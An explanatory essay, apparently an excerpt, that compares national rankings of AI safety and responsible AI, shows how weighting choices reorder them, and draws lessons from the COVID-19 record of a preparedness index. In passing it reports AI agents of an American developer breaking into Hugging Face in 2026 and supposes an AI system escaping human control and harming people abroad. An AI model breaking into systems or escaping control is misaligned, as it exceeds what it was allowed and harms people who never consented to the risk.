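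Eight of the top ten countries are in the European Union. A foreword to the report attributes about two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the first edition to the EU's AI Act, so one law probably raised many countries' scores. The index doesn't assess AI companies' conduct, although people's safety in Estonia may depend more on a laboratory in California than on their own government.

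The index penalizes governments that use AI in ways that seriously threaten human rights, such as mass surveillance. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence of such systems in 35 countries. One system reduces a country's score by 4%, and the penalty is capped at 10% for four or more. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well.

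### The closest thing to an index of catastrophic risk

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from a Beijing group led by the computer scientist Yi Zeng, is the only one of these rankings with a section on existential risk. It scores 40 countries on their security environment, safety institutions, laws and policies, research, international participation and "existential safety preemption". The United States came first with 76 out of 100, followed by Britain with 74.6 and China with 72.7.

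Most of these scores measure activity. For example, the score for international participation counts how many of ten declarations, meetings and joint statements a country took part in. Denmark, an EU member, took part in none and came 37th overall, although the EU signed one of the declarations.

The score for institutions is even less reliable as a sign of safety. The index lists Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security as a national AI safety institution, and Argentina came 13th, just ahead of Italy. But the Argentine security ministry created the unit in 2024 to fight crime with AI, including by trying to predict where it will happen. Such a unit does nothing to make AI models safer, and it could put people under surveillance.

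The existential safety score doesn't measure the probability of a catastrophe either. Sixty percent of it depends on whether the government has a strategy for preventing existential risk, and the index found no such strategy in any country. The other 40% depends on grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave to the plans of six AI companies in the United States, Britain and China. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D+.

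A country without a frontier developer scores zero for existential safety, even if its people are no more likely to die in an AI catastrophe than Americans are. The United States gets some credit because companies based there have plans, though weak ones, for preventing a catastrophe their own models might cause.

Zeng also co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a more cautious assessment of 24 countries, based on data up to 31 August 2026. Its 22 indicators measure readiness, such as whether a country can test models and trace what AI agents do, and it is explicitly not a ranking. Most of the countries had done better at setting up laws and agencies than at testing AI systems or checking that companies kept their promises. Only about a fifth had stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems could do once in use. The assessment excludes military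 AI, so it can't show which countries AI-aided wars would endanger.

The table shows how much the three rankings differ. The ranges in the third column show how far a country's rank moved when researchers changed how they calculated it.

| | IMF score, from 0 to 1 | Rank in the responsible AI index, out of 135 | Rank in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.80 | 40 (38–51) | 6 |
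| United States | 0.77 | 27 (21–33) | 1 |
| China | 0.63 | 42 (40–72) | 3 |
| India | 0.49 | 46 (37–55) | 15 |

Norway ranks first in the responsible AI index but 28th in the AI safety index. A country's scores can differ this way without any of them being wrong, because it can be quick to adopt AI, weak at protecting rights and active in safety research. But none of the indices estimates how many people in a country a catastrophe would harm, so none of them ranks countries by catastrophic risk.

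### How weights decide the order

Even when researchers agree on the indicators, they can reverse a ranking by changing the weights. Suppose country X scores 0.9 on governance and 0.3 on infrastructure, while country Y scores 0.5 and 0.6. X ranks higher if the two indicators count equally (0.60 to 0.55), but Y ranks higher if infrastructure makes up three-quarters of the score (0.575 to 0.45).

| Method | X | Y | Who is ahead |
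|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.55 | X |
| Average with three-quarters of the weight on infrastructure | 0.45 | 0.575 | Y |
| Geometric mean with equal weights | 0.52 | 0.55 | Y |

Y overtakes X when infrastructure gets more than about 57% of the weight. Y also scores higher with equal weights if researchers multiply the scores, as INFORM does, because a geometric mean penalises X's weak infrastructure more heavily. Each country's underlying scores are the same in all three rows.

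The weights in an index usually come from somebody's judgement. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) explain that members of the index's team divided 100 points among its parts for the first edition. The current weights follow the same reasoning, with 60% for government policy, 30% for conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity, and 10% for civil society. That is reasonable for an index of government action, but somebody who distrusted governments might give 60% to civil society and 10% to government policy.

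Adeleke and colleagues also recalculated the ranking with different weights, scales and ways of combining the scores. Norway stayed first throughout the published range. South Africa, officially 77th, ranged from 48th to 79th. China could fall by 30 places but rise by only two, perhaps because it scores much higher on government policy than on civil society. Countries at the top and bottom moved least, so the index is more reliable for separating Norway from South Sudan than for ordering the countries in between.

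These ranges are useful, and other indices should publish them. But they show only how much the results depend on the choice of calculation. Norway's narrow range doesn't show that it is the safest country, because every version of the calculation uses the same information about policies and conditions.

The IMF got equivalent results when it replaced its simple average of the indicators with a statistical method for combining them. This is probably because rich countries do well on nearly every indicator, so the weights matter less. An AI risk index would be more sensitive to the weights, because wealth tends to raise exposure while lowering vulnerability.

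### What COVID-19 revealed about a preparedness ranking

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check an AI index against real outcomes. The closest test is COVID-19, which spread around the world a few months after the Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019. The index scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first with 83.5 out of 100, Britain second with 77.9, and New Zealand 35th with 54.

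The early results looked very bad for the index. Aitken and colleagues reported in 2020 that countries with higher scores had suffered more from COVID-19. But their figures had two serious problems, so the result didn't necessarily mean that preparation was useless.

COVID-19 figures partly reflect how well countries detect and report cases and deaths. A country with many laboratories finds more of them, so good preparation can make its figures look worse. Tanzania's government stopped publishing COVID-19 figures in the spring of 2020, which made the country seem almost untouched in official data.

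The other problem was that death rates depend on how old a population is. Suppose everyone catches a disease that kills 2% of people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. It would kill 0.48% of the population in a country where 20% of people are over 65, but only about 0.16% in a country where 3% are. The older country would have about three times the death rate even if its hospitals were just as good.

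Later studies tried to correct for these problems but still disagreed. In 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet*. After allowing for age and other differences, they found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the chance that an infection would kill. Trust was a better predictor. They estimated that the world might have had about 40% fewer infections if people everywhere trusted one another as much as Danes do, assuming that trust was the cause.

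Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable result in 2023. They used estimates of excess deaths, which largely avoid the reporting problem, and adjusted them for age. Countries with higher preparedness scores then had *lower* death rates. But the link didn't appear when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead of their main source. Some members of the team had also helped create the index, which is another reason to want an independent check.

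The index probably measured something useful but was a poor guide to how an individual country would fare. A high score meant that a country had laboratories, plans and trained staff, but its leaders might still use them badly and its people might not cooperate.

AI indices have the same weakness, and there is less evidence behind them. The Global Health Security Index could draw on decades of experience with epidemics, but researchers still disagreed about its value after millions of deaths. The United States ranked first in the AI safety index, as it had in the health index, but in 2026 AI agents belonging to a leading American developer broke into Hugging Face.

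### Why worry isn't exposure

Opinion surveys can compare public concern about AI across countries, but they don't directly measure risk. In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, with roughly 1,000 people in most of them. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

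Public worry is probably a poor measure of a country's exposure to AI risk. Americans were about three times as likely as South Koreans to report worry in Pew's survey, but they are unlikely to be three times as exposed, since South Korea is also rich and highly connected, and it borders a nuclear-armed enemy. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, so a person worried about fake videos and a person worried about extinction could give the same answer.

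People can also be exposed to risks from AI even if they have heard little about it. In the Pew survey, about half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in advanced economies generally trust AI less and see less benefit in it than people in developing ones. Rich countries also have more jobs that AI could affect, so public worry there may partly reflect greater exposure to changes at work. But this wouldn't make worry a good measure of the danger from war or famine, which could be greatest in countries where people are optimistic about AI.

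The samples also leave out many of the most vulnerable people. Pew's survey included Kenya, Nigeria and India but not China or any low-income country. Gillespie and colleagues covered more countries in 2025, surveying over 48,000 people across 47, but they recruited through online panels, which miss people without internet access.

Surveys are much better evidence of what people want from those who control AI. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. In the typical country, neither of the two governments with the most power over frontier developers had the trust of a majority. That is a good reason to give outsiders more say, though it doesn't measure how likely they are to be harmed.

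### What a usable comparison would need

A usable comparison would score each hazard separately, because countries rank differently on different hazards. A single overall score would hide these differences, which a government needs to know when choosing between backup systems and grain reserves. Extinction should have its own entry, since it would affect every country equally and so wouldn't change the ranking.

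Each estimate would need a range. The earlier cyberattack example used exact, invented figures, which gave country B a higher expected share harmed than country A. The next table uses less certain figures.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attack in a year | 5–20% | 2–10% |
| Exposure | 80% | 30% |
| Vulnerability | 0.5–2% | 5–15% |
| Expected share harmed per year | 0.02–0.32% | 0.03–0.45% |

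The ranges overlap almost completely, so they would no longer justify ranking B as the riskier country. Governments could still use the figures to choose precautions. B's risk comes mostly from its high vulnerability, which it can reduce with backups, while A has more to gain from limiting how much of the country one attack can reach.

The ranges could come partly from expert surveys like the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, if the experts rated countries instead of types of actor and more of the experts came from poor countries. The probabilities would depend on how AI develops, so it would make sense to estimate them for several scenarios.

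The hardest requirement for an index to meet is including harm that crosses borders. Malawi has no frontier developer, so the chance that an AI system built there will escape human control is close to zero. If an index multiplied its dimensions as INFORM does but counted only hazards that begin within each country, it would give Malawi a near-zero score for risk from loss of control.

Now suppose that each of two foreign countries has a 2% yearly chance of an AI failure that would reach 30% of Malawians and seriously harm 10% of those it reached. The expected share of Malawians harmed would be:

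2 × 2% × 30% × 10% = 0.12% per year

That is more than country A's 0.08% in the original cyberattack example, and all of it would come from abroad. Economic harm can cross borders too. Murugan and colleagues find that Tajikistan's exposure to AI at work rises from below average to above average once they count the money Tajik workers send home from Russia.

A second column could estimate how much harm each country might cause elsewhere. The United States and China would probably score very high, because they have most of the frontier developers. Most current indices don't include such an estimate, so the United States can rank first for AI safety while other countries bear part of the risk from its companies.

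Much of the information needed to rank countries by AI risk doesn't exist yet. The World Internet Conference found that only about a quarter of its 24 countries had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and that sharing warnings across borders was also weak. Until governments collect these reports, an index that relies on public records may rank a country that hides or never notices its incidents as safer than one that publishes them.
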